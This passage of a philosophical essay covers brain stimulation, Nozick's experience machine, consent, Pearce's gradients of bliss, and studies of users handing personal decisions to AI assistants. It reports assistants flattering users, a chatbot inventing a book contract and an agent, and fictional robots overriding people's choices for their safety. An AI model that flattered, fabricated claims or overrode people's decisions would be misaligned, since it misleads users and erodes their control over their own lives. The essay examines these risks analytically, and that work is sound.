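A man and a woman with modern implants had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, a region central to motivation. The man did not know whether his electrode was on, but he remarked that he was in Cologne, had never visited the cathedral and planned to go, which he did the next day. The woman wanted to take up bowling again after 12 years. Their doctors reported no effects on liking.

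The evidence that Heath's electrodes did not produce pleasure is weaker. Heath wrote that his patient B-19 had "feelings of pleasure, alertness, and warmth". Berridge and Kringelbach answer that Heath never quoted B-19 saying that it felt good, and that the current made him want sex but never replaced it. The missing quotation is weak evidence about what B-19 felt fifty years ago. Heath's *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) provides better support, because it found that two patients stimulated themselves at high rates for reasons other than pleasure.

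Brain stimulation probably does give some people pleasure. *Acute Effects and the Dreamy State Evoked by Deep Brain Electrical Stimulation* describes a man who laughed during stimulation of his amygdala and said he "could do this all day". Berridge and Kringelbach accept that stimulation might cause pleasure and that it can relieve pain and depression. They argue that pressing a button for stimulation doesn't show whether the person feels pleasure, relief or strong wanting. The person may not know either, because strong wanting can feel much like pleasure.

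This bears on whether people who keep pressing are choosing to. Economists often judge how much people value something by what they will give up to get it. By that standard, the woman with the thalamic implant valued the stimulator above her family and her health. But what she gave up measured how much she wanted it, and that desire had become disconnected from nearly everything else she cared about. When she begged to have it taken away, she was close to Frankfurt's unwilling addict. Her demands to have it back are harder to interpret, because the device was meant to treat a painful illness and some of those demands may have been sensible.

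An engineered desire can also be welcome. *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa* discusses a few patients whom stimulation seems to have helped eat and gain weight. Someone who wishes she wanted food, and gets a device that makes her want it, arguably has more control over her life than before.

Someone trying to engineer pleasure could easily produce wanting instead. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes the brain's liking circuit as small and fragile, and its wanting circuit as large and robust. A company that tuned a product to maximize how often customers returned would be tuning it for wanting, which may already be happening with AI companions. Customers might come to want the product intensely without enjoying it much.

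### The machine Nozick offered

Suppose engineers got past this problem and could give people as much real enjoyment as they liked, for life. The American philosopher Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) whether anyone should accept such an offer. In his thought experiment, "superduper neuropsychologists" can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. You plug in for life, but every two years you come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose your next two years of experiences from a large library. While you are in the tank, you believe it is all really happening.

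Robert Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug into the experience machine, for three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. We also want to be a certain kind of person, and there is no answer to whether someone who has floated in a tank for years is brave or kind. Finally, the machine would confine us to a world that people had made up.

Nozick returned to the experience machine in *The Examined Life* (1989) and revised it to rule out some practical reasons for refusing. Friendly, trustworthy beings from another galaxy now run it. Everyone else can use one too, so nobody has to stay out to look after others. You will not remember plugging in, and you can program some uncertainty so that you can still be surprised. Nozick specified that the question was whether to enter for the rest of your life, not whether to try it for a while.

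His target was hedonism about wellbeing, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it. If hedonism were true, entering the machine would be very good for us. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* distinguishes two ways to argue from people's refusal that hedonism is false. The first deduces that reality has value in itself from the fact that most people value contact with it. That doesn't follow, since a majority can value something that isn't worth valuing. The second argues that the best explanation for so many people valuing reality is that it really is good for them. This version is much stronger, but it fails if something else explains the refusals better.

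### Who gets in, and who gets out

Most people refuse to plug into the experience machine. In a 2014 study by the philosopher Dan Weijers, 84% turned down Nozick's original machine, and Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found in 2018 that 71% turned down a shorter version. But about a third of those who refused in Weijers's study worried about problems that Nozick had ruled out, such as the machine breaking down.

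In 2016, Ben Bramble argued that Nozick's experience machine couldn't supply the pleasures of love and friendship because AI was still too poor at conversation and facial expression. That was a reasonable remark about the technology of the time, though Nozick had stipulated a perfect simulation. The argument is less convincing now that many people have grieved for a chatbot.

In 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking people to imagine learning that they had always been in a machine and could now leave. 87% preferred to stay if their real life was in a maximum security prison, and half chose to stay even if they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

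Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, explains both patterns by status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. People tend to value avoiding a loss about twice as much as an equal gain, so a swap has to offer roughly twice what it takes away to look worth making. In one experiment he cites, researchers randomly gave students a mug or a chocolate bar and let them exchange it, and only about 10% did. In another, two groups of electricity customers had services that differed in price and reliability. About 60% of each group preferred their own service, and 6% preferred the other group's.

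Weijers's own thought experiment makes it easy to feel the pull of a familiar life. You learn at a conference that you live in a machine, and you take a pill that shows you reality. Reality is a little duller than what you are used to. Most of your friends don't exist there, and after a few conversations with your father, you realize he is not the man you know as Dad. Weijers has found that far more people choose the machine in this case than in Nozick's version.

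Comparing the two cases amounts to a reversal test, which Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in 2006. If people reject a change in both directions, perhaps they just dislike change. But each of De Brigard's cases still makes one option the status quo, as Weijers pointed out. To give neither option that advantage, Weijers invented a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all of Boris's best experiences came from the machine. Of the people asked, 54.5% said a life in the machine would be best for him.

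Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that this still doesn't test hedonism, because Boris would be so much happier in the machine. Someone can think that reality matters but that a lot of extra pleasure matters more. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy and asked again, 73 of 81 people chose reality for Boris. Of the other eight, seven had ticked the wrong box or still thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

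| Survey | Where the person starts | Share choosing the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers, Nozick's original | Outside | 16% |
| Hindriks and Douven, short version | Outside | 29% |
| De Brigard, reality is a prison | Inside | 87% |
| De Brigard, reality is wealth in Monaco | Inside | 50% |
| Weijers, Boris happier in the machine | Half in, half out | 54.5% |
| Rowland, Boris equally happy in both | Half in, half out | 10% |

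The reversed cases weaken Nozick's evidence against hedonism, but they don't support hedonism either. If people cared only about pleasure, nearly everyone who expected to enjoy Monaco would have chosen to leave for it. Yet half chose to stay in a life that was unreal and quite possibly less fun, so they must have cared about something besides pleasure, probably familiarity.

The starting point isn't the only thing that affects people's choices, though. De Brigard's two groups both began inside the machine, and what awaited them outside changed the result by 37 percentage points. His samples were also small, and his scenarios differed from Nozick's in several ways, so we can't measure the bias by subtracting 16% from 50%.

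Rowland's result is the best evidence here that most people reject hedonism. A hedonist should say that it makes no difference which of two equally happy lives Boris chooses, and only one of the 73 participants who picked reality took that view when explaining their answer. The result shows that people prefer reality when happiness is equal, but not that they would give up much happiness for it. Participants were also advising a stranger, and might have chosen differently for themselves.

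"Bias" may not be the right word. Weijers counts a preference for the familiar as irrational only when it exceeds what the thing is really worth to the person. He notes that a parent can sensibly treasure a child's first shoes, though they are worthless to others. Someone who goes back into the machine for her husband, having learned that he is part of a program, may be making a mistake, but it seems unfair to her to call it the same mistake as keeping a mug.

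### Consent at the door and consent inside

Surveys about the experience machine make it harder to rely on consent. Most people say they would refuse to enter the machine, but many say they would stay if they were already in it. Their answers depend partly on whether they are asked to imagine starting outside the machine or inside it.

Suppose a company moved people into an engineered life by small steps and then found that 80% of them were content to remain. We could infer little from this about whether they would have agreed to the whole change at the beginning. Initial refusals deserve the same suspicion. If most people in a survey said they would never accept some new technology, their answers might mainly reflect the fact that they didn't have it yet. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the majority against plugging into the experience machine could disappear as virtual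 reality becomes more familiar.

The most convincing evidence would be agreement between people inside the machine and people outside it. If those outside wanted to enter and those inside, knowing where they were, wanted to stay, their agreement would be hard to attribute to a preference for the status quo. If each group preferred its own life, there would be a good case for keeping both available and making it easy to move between them.

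Nobody inside Nozick's 1989 machine can consent to being there, because nobody inside remembers entering. The people in De Brigard's cases have a choice only because someone tells them they are in a machine. A right to leave is useless to people who don't know they are inside, so their ability to leave depends on someone outside who still has the means and the motive to interrupt.

The philosopher L. A. Paul describes a deeper problem with consenting before entering. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she asks you to imagine that you can become a vampire. All your friends have done it, and they say it is wonderful but you can't understand until you try. Such an experience is transformative in two ways. It teaches you what something is like, which you couldn't have learned otherwise, and it changes what you care about.

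Both ways break the usual method of making a decision, which is to multiply the value of each possible outcome of acting by its probability and add up the results. You can't assign those values if you don't know what the outcomes would be like. If what you care about will change, you also need to know whether to judge the outcomes by what you care about now or by what you will care about afterwards. Paul suggests that you decide whether you want to find out who you would become.

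One reply is that you can ask people who have done it. Many vampires recommend the change, and we rely on other people's testimony all the time. But their testimony has the same weakness as consent given after the change. Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), instead averages over the values of your present, past and future selves. This requires giving each self a weight, and people could reasonably disagree about how much weight to give a self that exists only if they plug in.

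Paul's problem is probably worse for brain stimulation than for Nozick's machine. The machine simulates experiences such as writing a novel or making a friend, which people can more or less imagine. But an implant that changes what someone wants also changes the person who has to judge it. According to *Losing Meaning*, some patients treated with deep brain stimulation reported feeling alienated, more impulsive or "like a robot", though researchers disagree about how common such changes are and whether the stimulation causes them.

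### Trials, exits and promises

The simplest remedy is a trial period. It addresses Paul's first worry, since you find out what the experience is like before committing. It doesn't address the second if the trial itself changes your values or leaves you with a craving. A short trial can also mislead you because the appeal may fade later, as it did with the warm chatbots.

A trial would be better evidence if people gave their verdict some weeks after it ended. But recovering addicts may crave a drug for years after they last took it, so a person who still asks to go back after a month is not necessarily showing good judgment.

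Nozick's 1974 machine let people out for a break every two years, but these exits are an odd safeguard. In Weijers's study, 9% of the people who refused to go in said, in effect, that coming out every two years would be depressing, so the exit was a reason for them to refuse. A person who is confused and has only ten minutes out of the tank is also in a poor position to reconsider her life, and would probably choose two more years.

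Longer exits would help, as would changing the default so that a person stays out unless she takes steps to return. She would also need somewhere to go. If she has given up her flat and nobody in town has heard from her for two years, her decision to return would mostly show how bad loneliness is. For medical devices, the exit may simply bring back the illness. *Qualitative studies involving users of clinical neurotechnology* lists an interview study of ten Parkinson's patients with brain implants, titled "Woe Betides Anybody Who Tries to Turn me Down". A regular month without treatment would be cruel to someone whose tremor returns when the stimulation stops.

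An advance directive is an instruction a person gives about how others should treat her later, when she may want something else. Ulysses gave one when he had his sailors tie him to the mast before they passed the Sirens. The woman with the thalamic implant tried something similar and failed, because whoever held the stimulator gave it back when she demanded it. Gambling self-exclusion schemes deal with this by handing the decision to someone who can't give in. In Britain, a service called GAMSTOP lets a person bar herself from all licensed gambling websites for six months, a year or five years, and won't lift the ban early if she changes her mind. She can still find an unlicensed site, but that takes some effort.

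Ending a life that someone now enjoys is far more serious than barring her from a website, and two American legal theorists disagreed about whether her earlier wishes could justify it. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin considered a woman with dementia who is plainly happy but had earlier asked to be allowed to die in that condition. He thought her earlier wishes should govern because they expressed her view of what her whole life was about. Rebecca Dresser replied that the happy woman has to live or die by the decision, and that people often write such directives with little idea of what the later state will be like. The second objection is Paul's point again, this time supporting the person already in that state.

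Directives look most defensible when they are limited and reversible. "Take me out for three months after two years, and then ask me" is much easier to justify than "never let me back in". But even a modest directive gives someone power over the person who wrote it. Pettit would want to know who holds that power, and whether anyone could stop them from pulling her out for their own reasons or leaving her in the machine because it was more profitable.

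### Pearce's alternative

David Pearce, a British philosopher, thinks people need not choose between ordinary misery and a tank. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, first published online in 1995, he proposes using biotechnology to abolish suffering. He wants people to live on what he calls gradients of bliss, rather than be as happy as possible all the time. Good events would still feel better than bad ones, but even a bad day would feel wonderful by present standards. Pearce rejects wireheading, the life of the rat on the pedal, largely because somebody in constant, uniform bliss would have no reason to get up.

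This might leave judgment intact. Suppose that feelings now run from −10 to +10, and that engineers replace each feeling *x* with 85 + 1.5*x*, so the new range runs from 70 to 100. Anything that felt better than something else still does, and a gamble that was worth taking on average still is. If people choose by comparing how things feel, they will make the same choices as before and enjoy them far more.

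Pearce's proposal also avoids Nozick's objection, because the novels people wrote and the friends they made would be real. When Hindriks and Douven offered people a pill that improved their experiences but left them in the real world, more accepted it than accepted the machine. People might gain little from discontent in what Nick Bostrom calls a solved world, where technology has dealt with every practical problem.

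Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, comes close to being a natural test of whether a person can be unusually cheerful and still run her own life. Abdella Habib and colleagues reported in 2019 that she has a rare genetic change and high levels of anandamide, a cannabis-like substance that the body makes. She is unusually cheerful and feels almost no pain and very little anxiety, and she has still run her own life, bringing up a family and working as a teacher. But she has often burned herself without noticing until she smelled the burning, because she lacks the warning that pain usually provides.

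The neuroscience gives Pearce mixed support. Liking and wanting have separate mechanisms, so engineers might be able to raise one without sending the other out of control. Berridge and Kringelbach report that anandamide increases rats' liking for sugar when researchers inject it into the right spot, which is about a cubic millimetre in size. Opioids in the same area can double liking, but they also make the rats want to eat more. Nobody has yet shown how to raise a person's whole range of feeling without changing anything else.

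Some critics think that a feeling should fit its cause. A father who feels wonderful at his daughter's funeral seems to have missed something, even if he felt better the day before. Pearce can reply that grief would still exist as a steep drop in happiness, and that people today are hardly in a position to insist that the drop must hurt. Readers will disagree, partly because nobody has felt the kind of grief he describes.

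For anyone concerned with opting out, a more serious objection is that the arithmetic preserves the order of feelings but removes the zero, below which life feels bad. People often leave a bad job or marriage before they have anywhere better to go, because staying has become unbearable. Somebody whose worst day scores 70 would still move if she saw a life that scored 90, but she might never go looking. Pearce expects a fall from 95 to 72 to motivate people as misery does now. Perhaps it would, since people do give up pleasant things for better ones. But a pleasant 72 might instead keep people in arrangements they would otherwise have fled, and whoever ran those arrangements would hear few complaints.

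Pearce's plan also relies heavily on changing genes before birth, so the people it affects most could not consent beforehand. He can fairly answer that nobody consented to the genes they have now, including those that make some people miserable for life. The children would grow up with engineered happiness, though, and if asked as adults whether they wanted to keep it, nearly all would probably say yes.

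## Handing personal decisions to an AI assistant

An AI assistant can take over people's decisions because they ask it to. Unlike a brain implant or experience machine, it doesn't have to affect their judgment by changing what they feel or want. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 639,000 conversations with Claude, the company's AI assistant, from March and April 2026. In roughly 6% of them, users asked what they should do in their own lives, mostly about their health, work, relationships or money.

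Each of these users could ignore the answer, so the decision was formally still theirs, though it is harder to say whether it was theirs in practice. A woman who asks Claude how to reply to her sister, reads the draft and presses send has made the final decision. But *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) points out that deciding whether to use a draft doesn't by itself give someone control over what the draft does.

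### Three kinds of distortion

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic at the time. The study looked for situational disempowerment, in which a person holds false beliefs, makes value judgments that are not their own, or acts against their values in a given situation. This can happen to an individual in a single evening, unlike gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as economies and states stop depending on them.

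In the paper's example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. In reality distortion, an assistant leads her to believe the forest is only scrubland. In value judgment distortion, she has the facts right, but the conversation pushes her, without her noticing, to put economic growth above the wildlife she cares about. In action distortion, she knows the facts and her own values but is short of time, so she asks the assistant to write her public comment, and the comment doesn't express what she thinks.

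A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the researchers usually couldn't tell whether a message reflected its sender's values. They mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could lead to one of these distortions. They compare it to seeing a doctor, who controls the prescriptions and explains the illness. Every appointment has this potential, but a good doctor uses that power for the patient's benefit, so a high rate of disempowerment potential doesn't imply a high rate of harm.

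To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, removed those that were plainly irrelevant, such as coding help, leaving about 110,000. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the potential for each kind of distortion in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. For action distortion, occasionally asking "should I send this now?" counts as mild potential, while handing over many decisions in several areas of life counts as severe.

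To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, giving 350 labels. Opus matched the label exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe".

The rarity of severe cases is a bigger problem. Opus found severe potential for reality distortion in 0.076% of all conversations, or about 1,140. If it wrongly gave that rating to 1% of the conversations it read, those mistakes could account for nearly all the severe cases, and a check of 50 conversations is too small to rule out that error rate. In a separate test, the screening model made the opposite error, discarding about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential. Sharma and colleagues warn readers not to treat their rates as precise.

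### How often it happens

The table combines figures from the paper with others from Anthropic's own summary of it.

| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0.076% | 0.5% | 0.048% |
| Value judgment | 0.048% | 0.5% | None found |
| Action | 0.017% | 0.9% | 0.018% |

The rates are low partly because people use Claude so much for technical work. About 40% of conversations involved software development, and under 1% of those had moderate or severe potential of any kind, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health. Even with low overall rates, Sharma and colleagues calculate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

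The last column counts conversations in which users gave some sign that a distortion had occurred. For reality distortion, a user might say that Claude had opened his eyes to a conspiracy. For action distortion, the user had to have acted on Claude's guidance and regretted it. This comes to about 720 conversations for reality distortion and 270 for action distortion, or roughly 10% and 2% of the conversations with at least moderate potential for each.

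These are probably undercounts, because someone who later regrets a message has little reason to tell Claude. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether anyone relied on Claude more over time.

Sharma and colleagues also had nothing to compare the conversations with. A man who sends his ex-girlfriend a bad message drafted by Claude might have written a worse one himself. In a later study, Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. Other companies' assistants and their users may also behave differently. Sharma and colleagues published their prompts so that other companies could run the same analysis, but outsiders can't repeat it on the original conversations because only Anthropic has them.

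### Asking for the script

The most common form of action distortion potential was what Sharma and colleagues call "complete scripting". In one group of conversations, users consulted Claude before nearly every message to someone they were attracted to. Claude wrote the words, chose the emojis, estimated the chances of success and advised waiting three or four hours before replying. The users seemed to send the text with few or no changes, then came back for the next one, often 50 to 100 times in one conversation. Other users asked for breakup messages or answers to interview questions.

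In about 50 cases, users said they had sent a message that Claude had drafted or coached them on, usually to a romantic interest, an ex-partner or a relative. Many regretted it immediately, and some said "it wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their intuition. Several of the relationships suffered, and some recipients blocked the sender.

The people who received these messages had even less choice. A man who thinks he is getting to know a woman through her texts can't opt out of an AI system he doesn't know about.

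Anthropic stresses that users were "voluntarily ceding" their agency, rather than being passively manipulated by Claude. They asked for verdicts and scripts and accepted them with little resistance. This seems right for most of them, but some were in no state to make a considered choice. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and disempowerment potential was more common in these. One group of users consulted Claude before doing almost anything, and even asked whether to shower or eat first.

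### Why users approve

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifiers to more than 500,000 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, about 80% of which had a thumbs up. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got better ratings than average for all three kinds of distortion. So did conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs.

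Users gave below-average ratings to conversations with signs of actual action distortion. But the classifier counted an action only if the user also regretted it. This excluded users who sent Claude's message and were delighted with the result, so low ratings were almost guaranteed. Anthropic's summary therefore goes too far in saying that users rate conversations poorly when they appear to have acted on them.

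Developers commonly train a preference model to predict how much people will like a reply, then reward the assistant for replies that score well. If people enjoy having decisions made for them, this training could teach the assistant to make more of their decisions.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model steers replies towards or away from disempowerment. They used 360 invented conversations, chosen because they were likely to draw disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus judged which were disempowering. The researchers then applied best-of-N sampling, which takes *N* replies and keeps the one that the preference model scores highest. The preference model has no influence when *N* is 1 and more as *N* grows, so the share of disempowering replies should fall if the model scores them lower than other replies. The share hardly changed, although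 Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Training with it would probably neither fix the problem nor make it much worse.

The examples in the paper make this result less worrying. In one, a user has a report due at five, hasn't eaten by early afternoon, can't think straight and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". In one reply, the assistant tells the user to stop, eat something and then work for 45 minutes. In the other, it gives much the same advice but adds that the user knows their own body best and asks what sounds doable. Opus labelled the first reply disempowering, and the preference model scored it much higher. Most hungry people with a deadline would probably prefer it too, and it is hard to see what they would lose. If many of the 360 conversations were like this one, the preference model was partly right not to penalise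 such replies.

Sharma and colleagues offer two explanations for users' approval. One is that ratings capture how people feel in the moment, so training on them rewards replies that people may later regret. The other is that people have a robust desire to defer. Asking the same users again a few weeks later could distinguish the two, since a robust desire should persist, but the researchers had no way to do that.

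For reality distortion, the first explanation is more convincing. Hardly anyone wants to believe in a conspiracy that doesn't exist, so when people who have come to believe in one give high ratings, they probably haven't noticed the mistake. The second is more plausible for much of the scripting, because many people struggle to write difficult messages and are glad of the help. Both can also be true at once, since a woman may sincerely want someone else to decide and still be badly served by the answer that pleases her most.

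Developers can make their assistants less flattering. In the 2026 study, Claude was sycophantic in 25% of conversations seeking relationship guidance, often because it agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side. Anthropic trained its next models on invented scenarios of this kind, and Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in a test of relationship guidance, though other changes to the model may have contributed. Reducing flattery doesn't necessarily reduce delegation, since someone could still let a frank assistant make all their decisions.

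### The illusion of opting

Some decisions may be harder to delegate than others because of their size. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006) compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. When you take one of several identical boxes of corn flakes from a supermarket shelf, there is nothing to deliberate about, so you simply pick one (Oxford University Press, 2021). Big decisions, such as having a child, are difficult because they change the person who will have to judge them, they can't be undone, and the person remains aware of the life they didn't choose.

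Ullmann-Margalit called making such a choice knowingly "opting", a term unrelated to opting out. She contrasted it with converting, when a new outlook takes hold of a person, and drifting, when small steps add up to a change that the person never decided on. She had heard of a man who put off having children because he didn't want to become as boring as his friends who had them. He eventually had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. She wondered who could judge whether he had chosen rightly. L. A. Paul's vampire example raises much the same difficulty.

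Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that AI can make people feel they are opting when they are really converting or drifting. Ji starts from Paul's point that nobody can fully judge a transformative choice in advance. An AI system can still attach a score or a confident recommendation to each path, which makes one future look more settled than it is, and the person stops asking what kind of life it would be. An assistant might tell a student that she has a 70% chance of getting into medical school, but it can't tell her whether she will be glad to be a doctor once medicine has changed her. Although she may have plenty of options and feel no pressure, Ji thinks she is losing the ability to form, test and revise goals, which people develop with help from families, teachers and institutions.

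Ji's main example is a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poetry between twelve-hour shifts. Over several months, a chatbot praised his poems and claimed to have negotiated a contract with a 100,000-yuan advance. It gave him a real address where he was to meet an agent and sign, but neither the agent nor the contract existed. He printed more than 500 pages of the chat and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation.

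The chatbot's false claims explain most of what went wrong in this story, and those already fall under reality distortion. Ji's other example is a student who picks computer science because AI has made it look valuable, just as AI is reducing the need for junior programmers. Students have often trained for jobs that then changed, so this case doesn't show much about AI advice in particular.

The scripted conversations in Sharma and colleagues' study fit Ji's argument better. Users who delegated their actions mostly came back for instructions at each new step, rather than handing over increasingly large decisions. A wife who asks how to answer her husband's last text is making a small choice. After a hundred such texts, the marriage may be over. She would have drifted into that outcome even though she approved every message, and she might struggle to say when she decided to end the marriage.

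In *Transformative Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that experiences that change people pose no special problem for standard accounts of rational choice. If she is right, a good forecast is more useful for a big decision than Ji allows. But Chang also describes a second kind of transformative choice, in which a person is changed by the choosing itself and not by what happens later. This may be a better reason to keep some decisions for yourself. If committing to a marriage is partly what makes someone a devoted husband, an assistant could recommend the right woman, but he would still have to make the commitment himself.

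Ji wants AI systems to disclose what a prediction can't settle, and to consider how much a mistake would harm the particular user. The first should be fairly easy. Ji also asks institutions to keep records of the assumptions behind their advice, and to help people return to paths that bad advice led them to abandon. A college could hold a place open for a student who had followed a faulty recommendation, but nobody can hold a marriage open in the same way.

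### When delegating makes sense

People delegated important decisions long before AI. They let doctors choose their treatment, and some asked a brother to pick their pension. Ullmann-Margalit herself, in a 1999 article with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, treated delegation as one of several sensible ways to avoid working through every decision. Someone who lets an assistant plan her meals, manage her diary and prepare her tax return may have more energy for choices she cares about.

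Sharma and colleagues don't count deference as disempowering in itself. In their example, people have lost the ability to steer by the stars and gained GPS, but they still choose where to go and are more likely to get there.

In his account of authority, Joseph Raz argued that it normally makes sense to follow someone's directions if doing so helps you act on your own reasons better than working things out yourself. A patient with an infection, for example, will usually do better by following her doctor's directions. But Raz also held that in some matters it is more important to decide for yourself than to decide well. Most people would say this of choosing a husband but not of choosing an antibiotic. Many decisions are less clear, and people who value guidance from parents or priests may reasonably draw the line elsewhere.

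An assistant also differs from a doctor in ways that weaken the comparison. Doctors have legal duties to their patients and can lose their licences, and a patient can ask for a second opinion from someone with different training. An assistant that gives relationship advice usually has only one side of the story, and the company behind it can suddenly change how it responds. It is also unclear how much the advice helps. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 randomised trial, led by Lennart Luettgau, which found that people readily followed personal advice from AI but that it didn't improve their wellbeing.

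Many people have no doctor or lawyer to check an AI's advice against. Anthropic found users who said they had asked Claude because they couldn't get or afford a professional. Telling them to use their own judgment would be poor advice if the question is about a drug dose or an immigration form. If the AI's advice is accurate, it may well let them decide more things for themselves.

Delegation is also easier to defend when it is easy to reverse. The hungry user with the report gave up control of one afternoon and could take charge again after lunch. Someone who has asked an assistant every day for two years how to talk to her husband might find it much harder to stop. Sharma and colleagues treat losing a skill as disempowering only if people need it to see the world accurately or to act on their values. Working out what to say to a spouse is probably such a skill, unlike steering by the stars,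 which most people don't need for either purpose.

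## Living under a benevolent AI manager

Someone who relies too much on an assistant's advice can stop asking for it, but an AI that manages people's environment influences even those who never ask it for anything. Ana's brother, who is content in his AI-run building, is in this position. Suppose his name is Luis and he loves rock climbing.

Several writers have imagined lives like his and thought something was missing. They disagree about what is missing, and fixing one loss often doesn't fix another.

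### What might be missing

In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (Astounding Science Fiction, 1947), robots called humanoids follow a Prime Directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. When these duties conflict, they put guarding people ahead of obeying them. After a salesman named Underhill drives through a stop light, a humanoid tells him that driving is too dangerous for humans and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. The humanoids are always polite, offering free trials and asking people to sign over their property in exchange for service. But one tells Underhill, "You have no choice, really," when he says he intends to keep his business.

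The humanoids keep people safe by forbidding anything dangerous, exciting or new, according to the Kirkus review of *The Humanoids*. They have a good case for forbidding driving, since a careless driver can kill other people. The case for locking up Luis's ropes would be much weaker, because Luis is the person most at risk. If his building did lock them up, it could solve the problem by giving them back.

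In *Amputation of Destiny*, the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes how people could lose their central role even if machines treated them well. His example is the Culture, a rich and peaceful civilisation in the novels of Iain M. Banks, where superintelligent machines called Minds run the ships and cities. People there live in perfect health for about four hundred years. To feel useful, they help less advanced civilisations, but the Minds could do this faster and better. Yudkowsky compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia, who defeats the White Witch even though the four children are supposed to be the heroes.

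The Culture's people lack significance. Luis would lose it too if he volunteered with a mountain rescue team and drones began finding every lost walker within minutes. Yudkowsky suggests keeping superintelligences off the humans' playing field, or creating people whose emotional makeup lets them live happily beside greater minds. He thinks it would be useless to invent little roles that any Mind could fill better than people.

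Keeping the drones away would make Luis important again, but some walkers would die waiting for him. Yudkowsky avoids this trade-off by asking whether readers would prefer a world without Minds if its health, wealth and technology were the same. Many people might say yes, but a real society would probably have to give up some of these benefits to live without Minds.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom goes further and imagines a "post-instrumental" condition, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* contrasts this with earlier utopias, which still had problems such as scarcity and illness but handled them better. Even exercise is optional in Bostrom's world, so although Luis climbs partly to keep fit, a treatment could keep him just as fit while he lay on the sofa.

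Here Luis no longer needs to make an effort. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* lists some remedies Bostrom considers, including honouring traditions and receiving a "gift of purpose" from a friend who needs something from you personally. For example, Luis's niece might want to learn climbing from her uncle and not from a robot. Her request would give him a reason to train. It wouldn't make him significant in the way Yudkowsky has in mind, but it is better than an invented role because she really does want him to teach her.

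Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, raises another possibility in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He worries that people could end up "puppeted" by an AI that watches their every move and tells them exactly what to do and say. Their lives might be good in a sense, but they would lack freedom or any pride in what they had done. Suppose Luis climbs with an earpiece that tells him where to put each hand and foot. He is taking a real risk and his niece is watching, but the climb is hardly his own. Some of the people who sent messages that Claude had scripted felt something similar when they said "it wasn't me".

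Amodei thinks it is critical that AI models have their users' long-term interests at heart, in a way that thoughtful people would endorse. But the AI in Luis's earpiece might still be puppeting him even if it aimed only to serve his interests and was right about every handhold. Amodei's remedy works only if the model counts Luis finding his own way up the rock as one of those interests. A simpler remedy is for the AI to stay silent until Luis asks it a question.

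### How much help is too much

Under a benevolent AI manager, it is often hard to tell who is responsible for an outcome. *Free to Optimize* (Yudkowsky, 2009) gives an example. An AI wants you to end up with at least $1,000,000 and predicts that you will earn $999,750 on your own. It gives you $250, and you earn the rest. You seem to have made 99.975% of the money yourself. But if the AI had predicted that you would do nothing all year, it would have given you the whole million, so you were going to be a millionaire whatever you did.

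Yudkowsky compares this with an AI that gives you $1,000,000 outright and then leaves you alone. The table shows how your effort affects the result in each case.

| What you earn | Total if the AI tops you up to $1,000,000 | Total if the AI gives everyone $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

An AI that gives you a million dollars regardless of what you earn controls your life less than one that tops up your income to a million, even though it gives you more money, because every dollar you earn is an extra dollar. The top-up is in effect a 100% tax on everything you earn below a million. Some welfare systems have done much the same to poor people by cutting their benefits by a pound for every pound they earned.

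The example also shows why looking at what a manager actually does isn't enough. A $250 gift looks trivial unless you consider what the AI would have done if you had worked less. Similarly, Luis's building may determine how his life turns out even if it rarely intervenes.

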